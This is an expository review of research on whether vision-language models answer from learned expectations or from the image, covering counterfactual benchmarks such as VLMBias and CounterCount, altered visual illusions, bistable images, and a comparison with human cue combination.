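A model can correctly say how many legs an ordinary dog has either by counting them or by recalling that dogs have four. A picture of a five-legged dog can distinguish these methods, but a model may also get it wrong because it can't count legs or because the edit is unclear. Researchers therefore pair an ordinary image with a counterfactual version that differs only in the part the question is about. They also record which wrong answer the model gives, because a model that miscounts should sometimes answer "six", while one that recalls should always answer "four".

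A simple calculation shows what the pair adds. Suppose a model looks at the picture on a share L of the questions and recalls the answer on the rest. Recall always produces the prior answer, and looking produces the right answer with probability q on either kind of image. Then:

accuracy on ordinary images = (1 − L) + L × q

accuracy on counterfactual images = L × q

Subtracting the score on counterfactual images from the score on ordinary ones leaves 1 − L, the share of questions on which the model recalls the answer instead of looking. For example, a model that scores 90% on ordinary images and 50% on counterfactual ones would be recalling 40% of the time. When it looked, it would be right 50/60 of the time, or about 83%. Calculating either figure requires both scores.

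"Recalling" here means only that the model gives the answer it learned to expect, whatever the picture shows. The model may have encoded the fifth leg and still answered "four".

### VLMBias

The benchmark VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, made this kind of error widely known. It covers ordinary and altered versions of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Vo and colleagues tested five commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the ordinary versions correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17%, and they gave the prior answer about three quarters of the time. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly 2% of the time.

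The perfect score on ordinary images is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Vo and colleagues used 66 of them, against 1,392 images in the main test. Some of the questions also involve large numbers. A model can recall that a chess game starts with 32 pieces without being able to count the 31 on an altered board. When such a model answers wrongly, its expectation may not be the only cause.

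The patterned grids test an expectation that comes from the picture itself. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. Models counted the contents of that cell correctly 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers matched the pattern. A few dozen neighbouring cells can therefore be enough to cause this kind of mistake, even without learned facts about a familiar subject such as dogs.

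### Making the altered images

To make the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. People checked the results and kept 91 pictures, showing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

Image generators have learned many of the same regularities as VLMs, which makes it hard to produce test images that contradict them. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini often drew the usual four. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with their altered images. Two people labelled each picture without knowing what it was supposed to show, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if both gave the intended answer and found the picture clear. About 90% of the pictures with altered colours or shapes passed, but only 110 of 302 with altered leg counts did. Without this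 check, the test would have counted many correct descriptions of failed edits as errors.

Wang and colleagues also had Gemini redraw or generate the ordinary images. If they had used real photographs, a drop in accuracy on the altered images might have come from the difference between photographs and generated pictures. The drawback is that the ordinary and altered images are all synthetic.

### CounterCount

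*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of 554 matched pairs, covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. Google's Nano Banana image model drew each ordinary picture and then changed one part, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same, and people checked every pair. The altered images include a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels and a Japanese flag with two red circles. The researchers kept most of the counts small so that models would seldom fail just because they can't count that high.

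The researchers tested 14 open-weight VLMs and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on counterfactual ones, and every model did worse on the counterfactual images. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on counterfactual ones, below the open-weight models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A high score on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on the image.

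The prior answer made up 77% of the errors. Each question had four options: the visual answer, the prior answer and two other numbers close to them. If models had chosen among the three wrong options at random, the prior answer would have made up a third of the errors. It still made up about 74% when models had to supply their own number, so the options themselves did not cause this.

In the looking-and-recalling calculation, the drop of 42.1 points means that models recalled on about 42% of questions and were right about 85% of the time when they looked. The 42% estimate is close to the 39.1% of counterfactual images for which models gave the prior answer. It is slightly too high, perhaps because models also count a little worse when a picture is strange, which adds to the drop.

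Accuracy on counterfactual images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but accuracy on ordinary images did not decline in this way. This also suggests that the models recalled answers for ordinary images instead of counting, since counting gets harder as the number grows, while recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two.

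Models gave the prior answer for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered houses. People know exactly how many legs an insect has, but the number of chimneys on a house varies, so the expectation is probably much stronger for bugs. But bugs also have more legs than houses have chimneys, which may make them harder to count, and these results don't separate the two explanations.

Models missed removed parts much more often than added ones. They gave the prior answer 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it added something, such as two extra tails. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Even an ideal observer would have reason to treat the two cases differently, because one leg can hide behind another in a photograph. Seeing three legs is therefore only moderate evidence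 that an animal doesn't have four, while seeing five is very strong evidence. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since asking how many horns a unicorn has presupposes that it has some.

People got 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the counterfactual ones right. But these scores use the majority answer of 25 people on each question, which removes most individual mistakes. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Individual participants probably did better than 70%, because they first had to pass a ten-picture test. But six of those ten pictures were altered, so the participants, unlike the models, had already learned to expect strange images.

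Results from VLMBias also suggest that people are not always close to perfect, since they scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits. Those scores are still well above the models' 17%, so the gap between people and models is real, but it is probably less clear-cut than CounterCount's figures indicate.

### Taking the subject's name out of the question

The word "parrot" in the question "How many legs does this parrot have?" might prompt the answer "two". To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names with general words, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". Accuracy and the share of prior answers hardly changed.

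The picture alone is therefore enough to trigger the expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues also conclude that the knowledge must come from the visual side of the model, but their experiment doesn't test where the model learned it. As in the dog example, recognising the animal may trigger something the model learned from text.

Vo and colleagues tried the reverse by writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered image. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. This shows that words can strengthen the expectation. The researchers also take it as confirmation that the models learned the bias from text, but it is weak evidence of where the expectation came from.

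These results make "language prior" a confusing name for what CounterCount measures. If the phrase means an expectation triggered by the wording of a question, it doesn't fit most of these errors. If it means an expectation learned from text, it may well fit, but nobody has shown that it does.

### What shifts the balance

Several studies have tried to make models rely more on the picture. One of them, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether visual tools help, using PriVE-Bench, a set of 1,469 counterfactual images. The table compares the main results. The studies used different images and models, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable.

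| Change | Test | Models | Change in accuracy on counterfactual images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | VLMBias | 5 closed | +21.1 |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | CounterCount | 16 open and closed | +4.3 |
| Warn that images may be altered | CounterCount | 16 open and closed | +4.3 |
| Turn on thinking mode | CounterCount | 4 open | +3.8 |
| Add a crop or enlargement, whichever worked better | PriVE-Bench | 2 closed | +4.5 and +11.8 |
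| Add a crop or enlargement, whichever worked better | PriVE-Bench | 6 open | −5.7 to +0.5 |
| Show 16 worked examples | Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 32B and 235B | +15.1 and +27.2 |

Blurring an image or removing its background makes the subject harder to recognise. If recognition triggers the answer expected from prior knowledge, both changes should make that answer less common, and both did. In VLMBias, removing the background cut the share of such answers by 40.6 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 21.1, so about half of the answers that changed were still wrong. The models' strong expectations had hidden the fact that they also counted poorly.

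Blurring had a much smaller effect in CounterCount. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that the parts they left sharp often reveal the subject, since a bird's leg is recognizable on its own. VLMBias also changed some of its pictures more drastically. For images such as flags and game boards, removing the "background" could mean redrawing the image so that it looked quite different.

**Warning the model.** Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and added "Count only what you actually see." This tests whether the errors occur because models detect a dog's extra leg but interpret the question as being about dogs in general. The instruction rules out that interpretation, so if misreading were the main cause, most of the answers matching prior knowledge should have disappeared. Their share fell by only 4.8 points from 39.1%. The same warning made almost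 no difference to people, whose accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.8%.

Vo and colleagues similarly found that asking models to check their answers, or to rely only on details in the image, helped only marginally.

In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alzahrani and colleagues tested four open models in this mode, with up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning, and found an average gain of 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens and found no consistent benefit.

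Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as a model used more reasoning, then fell as the reasoning got longer still. They attribute the fall to overthinking. Models may instead reason for longer about pictures they find difficult, in which case the longer reasoning would be a result of the difficulty rather than a cause of the errors.

**Giving the model a closer view.** To test whether models fail because the important detail is too small, Sun and colleagues cropped or enlarged the relevant region themselves, so the models did not have to find it. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but even the better of the two methods lowered accuracy for five of the six open models. Averaged over models, the enlarged view reduced counting accuracy by 3.1 points and slightly increased the share of prior answers.

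PriVE-Bench is deliberately hard because its prompts state the usual fact before asking the question. Models got only 61% to 84% of its ordinary images right, so some of their failures have nothing to do with expectations. Still, the results are hard to explain if poor visibility is the main problem.

A model with access to tools may not use them. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 30% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%.

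Showing the ordinary and altered images together worked better. Seven of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested became more accurate, and GPT-5 gained 7.8 points. This method is useful for diagnosis, but someone asking about a new photograph will rarely have an unaltered copy to compare it with.

### Learning from worked examples

A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Wang and colleagues used this in-context learning to test whether models can't read the altered images or can but don't use the ability. Before each question, they showed the model up to 32 other pictures, each with the same kind of question and the correct answer. The tasks were counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another.

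With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The smaller 32B model gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of image. The 32B model's accuracy on ordinary images started at 86.9%, so it had room to improve. Models of around 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved overall.

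On leg counting, the 32B model gained 32.6 points on counterfactual images and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. It may have switched from recalling to counting on some questions, which should produce this pattern because the model would sometimes miscount the legs of ordinary animals when recall would have given the right answer. According to the looking-and-recalling calculation, the model started looking on about another 40% of the questions and was right about 82% of the time when it did.

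Wang and colleagues ran several controls on leg counting with the same model:

| What the 16 examples showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1% |
| Animals, with questions about legs | 54.4% |
| Flat shapes, with questions about how many there were | 43.5% |
| Animals, with questions about colour | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with questions about shape | 25.2% |
| Blank images in place of the animals | 28.4% |

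A longer prompt isn't enough, and neither are examples unrelated to counting. Examples of counting help, even when they include no animals and nothing that contradicts expectations.

The examples also helped when the question began with a statement of the usual fact, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs". Without examples, adding this statement lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples, accuracy rose to 51.0%, nearly as high as without the statement.

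Examples did not give models an ability they lacked. Wang and colleagues also asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, a task where no learned expectation interferes. Examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others.

Vo and colleagues found that examples of altered animals, such as five-legged pumas, did not help, and that some thinking models questioned whether the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples with too little variety in the answers. That is plausible, since a model that sees only the answer "five" has little reason to start counting. But Wang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, while Vo and colleagues' main results come from commercial ones. Nobody has run both sets of examples on the same models to settle the disagreement.

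The improvement resembles that of Bruner and Postman's students with trick playing cards. In both cases, a little experience with exceptions made later ones easier to identify.

The comparison is inexact in three ways. Practice with normal cards did not help the students, but counting flat shapes gave Qwen3-VL 32B about half the benefit of the full examples, so practice at the task itself mattered for the model. The model's examples also came with the correct answers, whereas the students had to work out for themselves that a card was odd. The students improved sharply after one to three trick cards, while the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

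It is also unclear what the models learned from the mixture of ordinary and altered animals. They may have learned that strange animals are common in this test, which would weaken the expectation, or that the task is to count what is visible, which would make them rely less on recall. Sixteen examples of only ordinary animals would help separate these explanations. Much like the normal cards, these examples would demonstrate counting legs without giving a model any reason to expect a strange animal.

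### Better results from leading models

Some leading models do much better when the strange part of a picture is an action. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAIT, a benchmark of 400 generated scenes in which the usual roles are reversed, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. The model chooses between a sentence that describes the scene and one that describes the usual version.

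Five people averaged 94.8% and took less than four seconds per question. The leading closed models were not far behind:

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% |
| Open models with a thinking mode | 54.5% to 68.3% |
| Open models without one | 32.8% to 47.5% |

Guessing between two sentences would give 50%. Most of the open models without a thinking mode scored below that, so they chose the wrong sentence more often than the right one. Some of them may also have tended to choose the same letter. LLaVA-NeXT scored 47.5%, but its F1 score, which is low when a model rarely chooses one of the options, was 0.349. A model that almost always answers "A" would get similar figures.

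In a second test, each model described the scene in its own words, and a stronger model then chose between the two sentences using only the description. Qwen3-VL-8B had chosen correctly 38.0% of the time when it answered directly, but stronger models using its descriptions chose correctly 76.2% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B could often describe who was chasing whom, but still picked the wrong sentence when given both. Here the wording probably does matter, because a language model assigns a much higher probability to "a tiger is chasing a rabbit" than to the reverse. The term "language prior" therefore describes this error better than it describes errors in counting legs.

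Asking for step-by-step reasoning on CAIT raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 38.0% to 64.3%, a far larger gain than thinking mode produced in CounterCount. Writing down who is doing what may be most of what CAIT requires, whereas describing a dog in writing doesn't help much unless the description includes a correct count of its legs. Reasoning also introduced new errors. Some models described the scene correctly and then rejected it as physically impossible. Others identified the right sentence but gave the letter of a wrong one.

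CAIT has no ordinary scenes, so the strange sentence is always the right answer, and a model that simply preferred strange sentences would score 100%. This is a particular problem for one of the remedies that Ling and colleagues tested. They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 60% of the scenes, and accuracy on the rest rose by 15 and 18 points. The models may have learned either to look more carefully or to choose the stranger sentence.

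The closed models' lead also doesn't extend to counting. In CounterCount, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both did worse than the best open models. One reason may be size, since CounterCount's two best open models had 27 and 31 billion parameters, while the open models in CAIT's main results had 16 billion or fewer. The tasks also differ, and a model can be good at working out who is chasing whom without being good at counting legs. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 date from mid-2026 and are the newest closed models in any of these tests, but CounterCount ran them with reasoning switched off, so their scores may understate their performance in normal use.

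## Visual illusions as a test of looking versus remembering

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. If a VLM answers that the lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised a famous figure and recalled the textbook answer. Both methods give the same answer, so a correct reply doesn't show which one the model used.

Making one of the lines clearly longer separates the two. Each way of answering then predicts a different set of replies:

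| Picture | Comparing the lines | Recalling the textbook answer | Being fooled as people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines with arrowheads | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
| Clearly unequal lines with arrowheads | Unequal | Equal | Unequal |
| Plain lines | Correct | No famous figure to recall | Correct |

Early tests mostly used the original illusions. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) found that larger models gave more human-like answers and suggested they were moving towards a human-like understanding of illusions. But textbooks also describe how illusions look to people, so a model could have learned the human answer from text.

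### Pictures that only resemble illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made versions of ten well-known illusions without the trick. In one, the Müller-Lyer lines had very different lengths. In another, an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Ullman called these pictures "illusion-illusions" because only a system that mistakes them for illusions gets them wrong. An earlier benchmark, HallusionBench, had used similar pictures as controls, but Ullman made them the main test.

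Ullman gave eight models the illusions, the look-alikes and simpler control pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro did best on the real illusions, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five models did poorly overall, scoring close to a model that gives the same answer for every picture.

When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models got nearly all the look-alikes wrong. They may have relied on the user's description, so their mistakes without this phrase are better evidence of recall. They even described some of the control pictures as illusions.

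Ullman used one look-alike per illusion, which was enough to show that the problem exists but not how large a difference a model needs before it stops giving the textbook answer.

### VI-Probe

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built VI-Probe to measure this. It covers 27 illusions, including 11 of size or length, 7 of colour or brightness, and 9 of orientation. Each original picture has ten versions altered by graded amounts so that the textbook answer is false. Each also has matched controls without the inducing pattern, the part of the picture that causes the illusion. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the controls are plain lines.

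The researchers asked every question in two opposite forms, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are they different?", and counted a picture as correct only if both answers were right. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same reply to both forms 47% of the time, so many of its errors may have come from the questions rather than the pictures. GPT-5 gave opposite replies to 92% of the pairs, but both replies were right for only 61%.

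To measure the effect of the inducing pattern, Sun and colleagues define an illusion multiplier:

R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| / (|accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls| + ε)

The constant ε is 0.001 and only prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% on original illusions to 4.45% on altered ones, a drop of 87.27 points. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. R is therefore 87.27/44.31, or 1.97. The same kind of change reduced GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the inducing pattern was present.

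| Model | Illusions, original → altered | Controls, original → altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% → 4.5% | 96.6% → 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% → 20.9% | 92.1% → 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% → 27.6% | 89.0% → 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% → 15.6% | 89.3% → 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% → 14.1% | 74.5% → 10.7% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.2% → 47.4% | 55.9% → 66.1% | 0.12 |

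Averaging scores on the original and altered illusions would hide most of this. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano have similar averages, 48% and 47%, but GPT-5 almost always gave the textbook answer and GPT-5 Nano did not.

Sun and colleagues conclude that different model families fail for different reasons. They interpret an R well above 1 as memory overriding vision (GPT-5), an R near 1 as competition between the two (Claude Opus 4.1), and an R below 1 as weak visual processing (the Qwen models).

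### Does R identify the cause?

If a model ignored the picture and always answered "equal", its accuracy on length comparisons would fall from 100% to 0% both with and without arrowheads. R would then be about 1, the score that supposedly indicates competition between memory and vision, even though the model uses no vision.

R also doesn't distinguish rises in accuracy from falls. In a separate test on size illusions, GPT-4o-mini scored 19.8% on the originals and 66.9% on the altered versions, a gain of 47.1 points, while its accuracy on the controls fell by 40.9 points. Its R is therefore 1.15, on the "memory" side of 1, even though the model did far better when the textbook answer was wrong.

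A low R can mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at only 22% on the original illusions, so it could not have fallen much further than it did. It lost 8.3 points on illusions and 63.8 on controls, giving an R of 0.13. Sun and colleagues call these falls nearly identical, but identical falls would give an R of 1. GPT-5 Nano has almost the same R as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, even though its accuracy rose in both conditions.

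A single label per family also hides differences between illusions. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer pictures right but none of the altered versions of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles make equal central circles look different in size.

R can therefore indicate that an inducing pattern matters, but not why. Some of Sun and colleagues' other tests give better evidence of the reason. In one, they removed the lines from the Müller-Lyer figure, leaving only the arrowheads, but still asked whether the lines were equal. GPT-5 gave the textbook answer every time. The question may have encouraged this by implying that there were lines, but GPT-5 can't have reached its answer by comparing them.

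They also plotted accuracy against the strength of the change. GPT-5 stayed between 0% and 5% on altered illusions at every strength, as expected if it was recalling the answer. But its accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the change became stronger. This is odd because a larger difference should be easier to see. The published dataset, *VI Probe*, labels its Müller-Lyer pictures with strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, skipping 1.0. If these numbers are ratios of the two lengths, a higher number doesn't always mean a larger difference, so the slopes are hard to interpret.

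In the most revealing test, Sun and colleagues added an instruction to disregard prior knowledge and judge only from the image. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions from 2.0% to 66.0% but lowered it on the originals from 98.4% to 14.1%. They conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. However, its average accuracy over the two kinds of picture fell from 50% to 40%, so it did not get better at telling equal targets from unequal ones and seems mostly to have switched its answers from "equal" to "unequal".

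This switch depended on the inducing pattern. With the same instruction, GPT-5 still got every original control right, so it did not start calling everything unequal. GPT-5 may be susceptible to the illusions much as people are, with its memory of the textbook answer normally hiding this. Another possibility is that it took the instruction as a request to describe how the figures look.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, tried to make the comparison easier by editing the pictures to weaken the inducing pattern, for example by isolating two circles and laying one over the other. With these edits, tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5% on a test derived from VI-Probe. This suggests that the model can often make the comparison when less of the famous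 figure remains. But some prompts also instructed it to answer "equal" unless the difference was dramatic, so the score can't be attributed to the edits alone. The score is also hard to reconcile with *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026), whose ranking for the same competition has a top score of 71.7%.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, instead let Gemini Flash models draw on the pictures. To check whether a line was straight, the models drew a straight line beside it. They usually put the new line in the right place, but often still called the original line straight even when it visibly curved away from the new one. Wang and Wang base this on reading transcripts and give no rate. Seeing the evidence more clearly was evidently not enough for the models to answer correctly, though only examining their internals could show whether they had encoded the gap between the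 lines.

### Measuring how much evidence a model needs

*Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* introduces IlluQuant, a dataset that continuously varies how closely a picture resembles a known illusion and how strong the visual evidence is. The researchers then fit psychometric curves, which relate the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a particular response. Psychologists have long used these curves to study human perception.

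A simple psychometric curve for comparing two lines is

log-odds of "unequal" = k × d − b

Here d is the difference in length, k is how much each unit of difference counts, and b is the strength of the expectation that the lines are equal. The model's threshold is d = b/k, the difference at which it answers "unequal" half the time.

Suppose a model expects equal lines by 20 to 1, so b is 3.0, and each percentage point of difference adds k = 0.3 to the log-odds that the lines differ. Its threshold is then a difference of 10%. If the expectation rises to 200 to 1, the threshold moves to about 18%, but the curve's slope stays the same. If k halves instead, the threshold moves to 20% and the curve becomes less steep. A full curve can therefore distinguish a strong expectation from a low k, which a single accuracy score can't do. It can't show whether k is low because the evidence is weak or because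 the model underweights it.

In IlluQuant, stronger cues to a familiar illusion made models substantially more likely to err towards the answer they had learned to expect. Making the visual evidence several times stronger only partly offset this effect. The threshold for detecting a difference may have shifted a long way. A model may also recall the answer to some pictures without comparing anything, in which case its accuracy would level off below 100% however large the difference became.

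### Pictures without a textbook answer

Using less famous pictures doesn't rule out recall. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 650 photographs of real-world illusions, such as misleading shadows and objects that blend into their background. The photographs came from search engines, so the models may have been trained on some of them. With thinking mode off, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. The test has no matched versions of the photographs without the illusion, so these scores don't show what caused the errors.

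Bistable images avoid the problem in another way, because they have two acceptable interpretations. In the best-known example, the duck-rabbit, the duck's bill is also the rabbit's ears. People usually report one animal at a time. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the LLaVA family on the duck-rabbit and on 50 pictures that change from one animal to the other when rotated. These pictures were newly generated, so the models could not have memorised them.

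Changes to the image shifted the answers in much the same way as they do for people. Rotating the duck-rabbit slightly changed the answer from "duck" to "rabbit". A red circle near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely. People look at roughly the same places when they report each animal.

Adding "It's Easter" to the question also made the models more likely to answer "rabbit", as the season seems to do for people. But when the picture showed only a duck, such hints almost never produced "rabbit". In these models, an expectation could influence the choice between two interpretations that the image supported, but could not replace what the image showed. Models given a five-legged dog or an altered Müller-Lyer figure, however, often give the expected answer instead of the one the image shows.

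Takatsuki and colleagues then studied how the hints worked inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They replaced the signals that determine which parts of the image the words draw on with signals from a run with an uninformative hint. These signals accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect. The hint apparently changed the answer with little change in which visual information the model retrieved, so its effect was closer to one on judgment than on perception.

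When asked to list every animal, the model put only about 10% of its probability on naming two animals in the ambiguous pictures, compared with at least 98% in pictures of a duck beside a rabbit. So it could name two animals, but it usually treated an ambiguous picture as showing only one.

The resemblance to people has limits. A person who keeps looking at the duck-rabbit will see it switch back and forth, whereas these models encode the image once. The models are also small and fairly old. According to Takatsuki and colleagues, a 2024 benchmark by Panagopoulou and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider range of bistable images and found that most image changes other than rotation had little effect, while small changes in wording often had a large one.

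### How people's and models' mistakes differ

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the inducing pattern fools people when the lines are equal, but they can still see an obvious difference when there is one. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 did the reverse, getting the original illusions right and the altered ones wrong. Sun and colleagues also measured how strong a change had to be for people to notice it about 95% of the time, and many models still gave the original answer when the change was much stronger than that. These models were repeating an answer associated with the picture, which is not how the illusion works in people.

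Newer models complicate this contrast. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a control without the inducing pattern and a version with the pattern reversed, so that in the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the other line should look longer.

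The models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time when Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, but they usually gave it when asked which line looked longer, even after being told that the lines were equal. The illusion similarly persists in people who know that the lines are equal.

The wording may have encouraged the models to pick a side, so Watanabe checked whether they picked the side the illusion predicts. Among answers that named a side, Sonnet with thinking on did so 85% of the time. Always answering "top" would score only 50%, because reversing the pattern reverses the predicted side. Haiku with thinking off scored 55%, barely above that.

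For several other figures, the models gave the illusory answer whether or not the pattern that causes the illusion was present. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

Sonnet's answers to the Müller-Lyer figure therefore depended on which way the arrowheads pointed, but the notches in the Kanizsa figure didn't affect its answers the way they would affect a person's. Even the Müller-Lyer result doesn't prove that the lines looked unequal to the model in any sense. As Watanabe notes, the model may have learned how people describe such figures, including which line they say looks longer.

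The correct answers about actual length don't show that these models have stopped relying on recall either. In the figures with arrowheads, the lines were always equal, so the textbook answer was always right. Watanabe made the lines differ in length only in the controls, where there was no famous figure to recall.

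## Do models weigh expectation and evidence by reliability?

People rely on their expectations more when they can't see well. If VLMs do the same, they should give the expected answer more often when a picture is blurred, and rarely when it is clear. The errors about five-legged dogs count against the prediction for clear pictures, but they don't show whether a model's answers depend on the quality of the evidence. To test that, researchers have to vary the quality in steps and measure how the answers change.

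### How people combine sight and touch

Psychologists developed this kind of test by giving people conflicting information from two senses. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, by looking at it, feeling it, or both. The ridge was virtual, so the height people saw could differ slightly from the height they felt. Ernst and Banks also added visual noise to make sight less reliable.

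They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could detect with each sense alone. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight, it was 4% without noise and 20% with the most noise. An observer who weights each sense by its precision should give sight a weight of

visual weight = (touch threshold)² / [(touch threshold)² + (visual threshold)²]

The formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise. When people used both senses, their judgements moved from the visible height towards the felt height as noise increased, roughly as the formula predicts. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second each ridge was present.

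People were blending the heights they saw and felt, rather than switching between the two senses. Their judgements were more precise with both senses than with the better sense alone, by about as much as the theory predicts. Relying on sight in 82% of trials and on touch in the rest would give sight the same average weight, but it couldn't produce that gain in precision.

The two heights never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks suggest that people might disregard one sense if the conflict were larger. Conflicts in tests of VLMs, such as a blue sky against a grey one, are usually much larger.

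People also don't always match the ideal observer. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) studied people judging the size of a disc held between thumb and index finger. People optimally combined the distance between their fingers with the curve of the disc against their skin. But in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, the group fell short of the ideal, even though 24 of 30 people became more precise when they could use both sight and touch. A VLM that falls somewhat short may therefore still be weighting evidence much as people do.

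### "Blind faith in text"

The corresponding test for VLMs usually sets a written passage against an image. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) added short texts to 5,500 questions about images. Some texts supported the correct answer, some supported a wrong one and some were irrelevant. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

Many models followed the misleading texts anyway, a pattern Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text". On everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. When its text-only and image-only answers differed and it gave one of the two, it chose the text-only answer 86% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet.

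Whether models weigh sources by reliability could matter for security. In one task, models identified a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. A phishing site can fill its code with another company's name. Misleading code cut Molmo-7B-D's accuracy from 87% to 41% but did not reduce GPT-4o's.

These figures show how often models follow the text, but not why. A model might give text too much weight, or the text might provide stronger evidence. For example, a model can read the colour of the sky directly from a sentence but has to infer it from a photograph. Deng and colleagues also found that a model's certainty about each source affected which one it followed.

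### Separating strength from weight

Barua and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a passage describes a grey sky and the photograph shows a blue one. They measure the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, so positive values favour "grey" and negative values favour "blue". They take this measurement four times for each question:

- with the question alone, which gives the model's expectation, π₀
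- with the question and the passage, which gives s_T
- with the question and the image, which gives s_V
- with everything together, which gives s_J

By Bayes' rule, s_T is the expectation plus the evidence from the passage. Subtracting π₀ therefore leaves the evidence, e_T = s_T − π₀. In the same way, e_V = s_V − π₀. If the passage and the image are independent given the answer, an ideal observer adds the two pieces of evidence to the expectation:

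s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀

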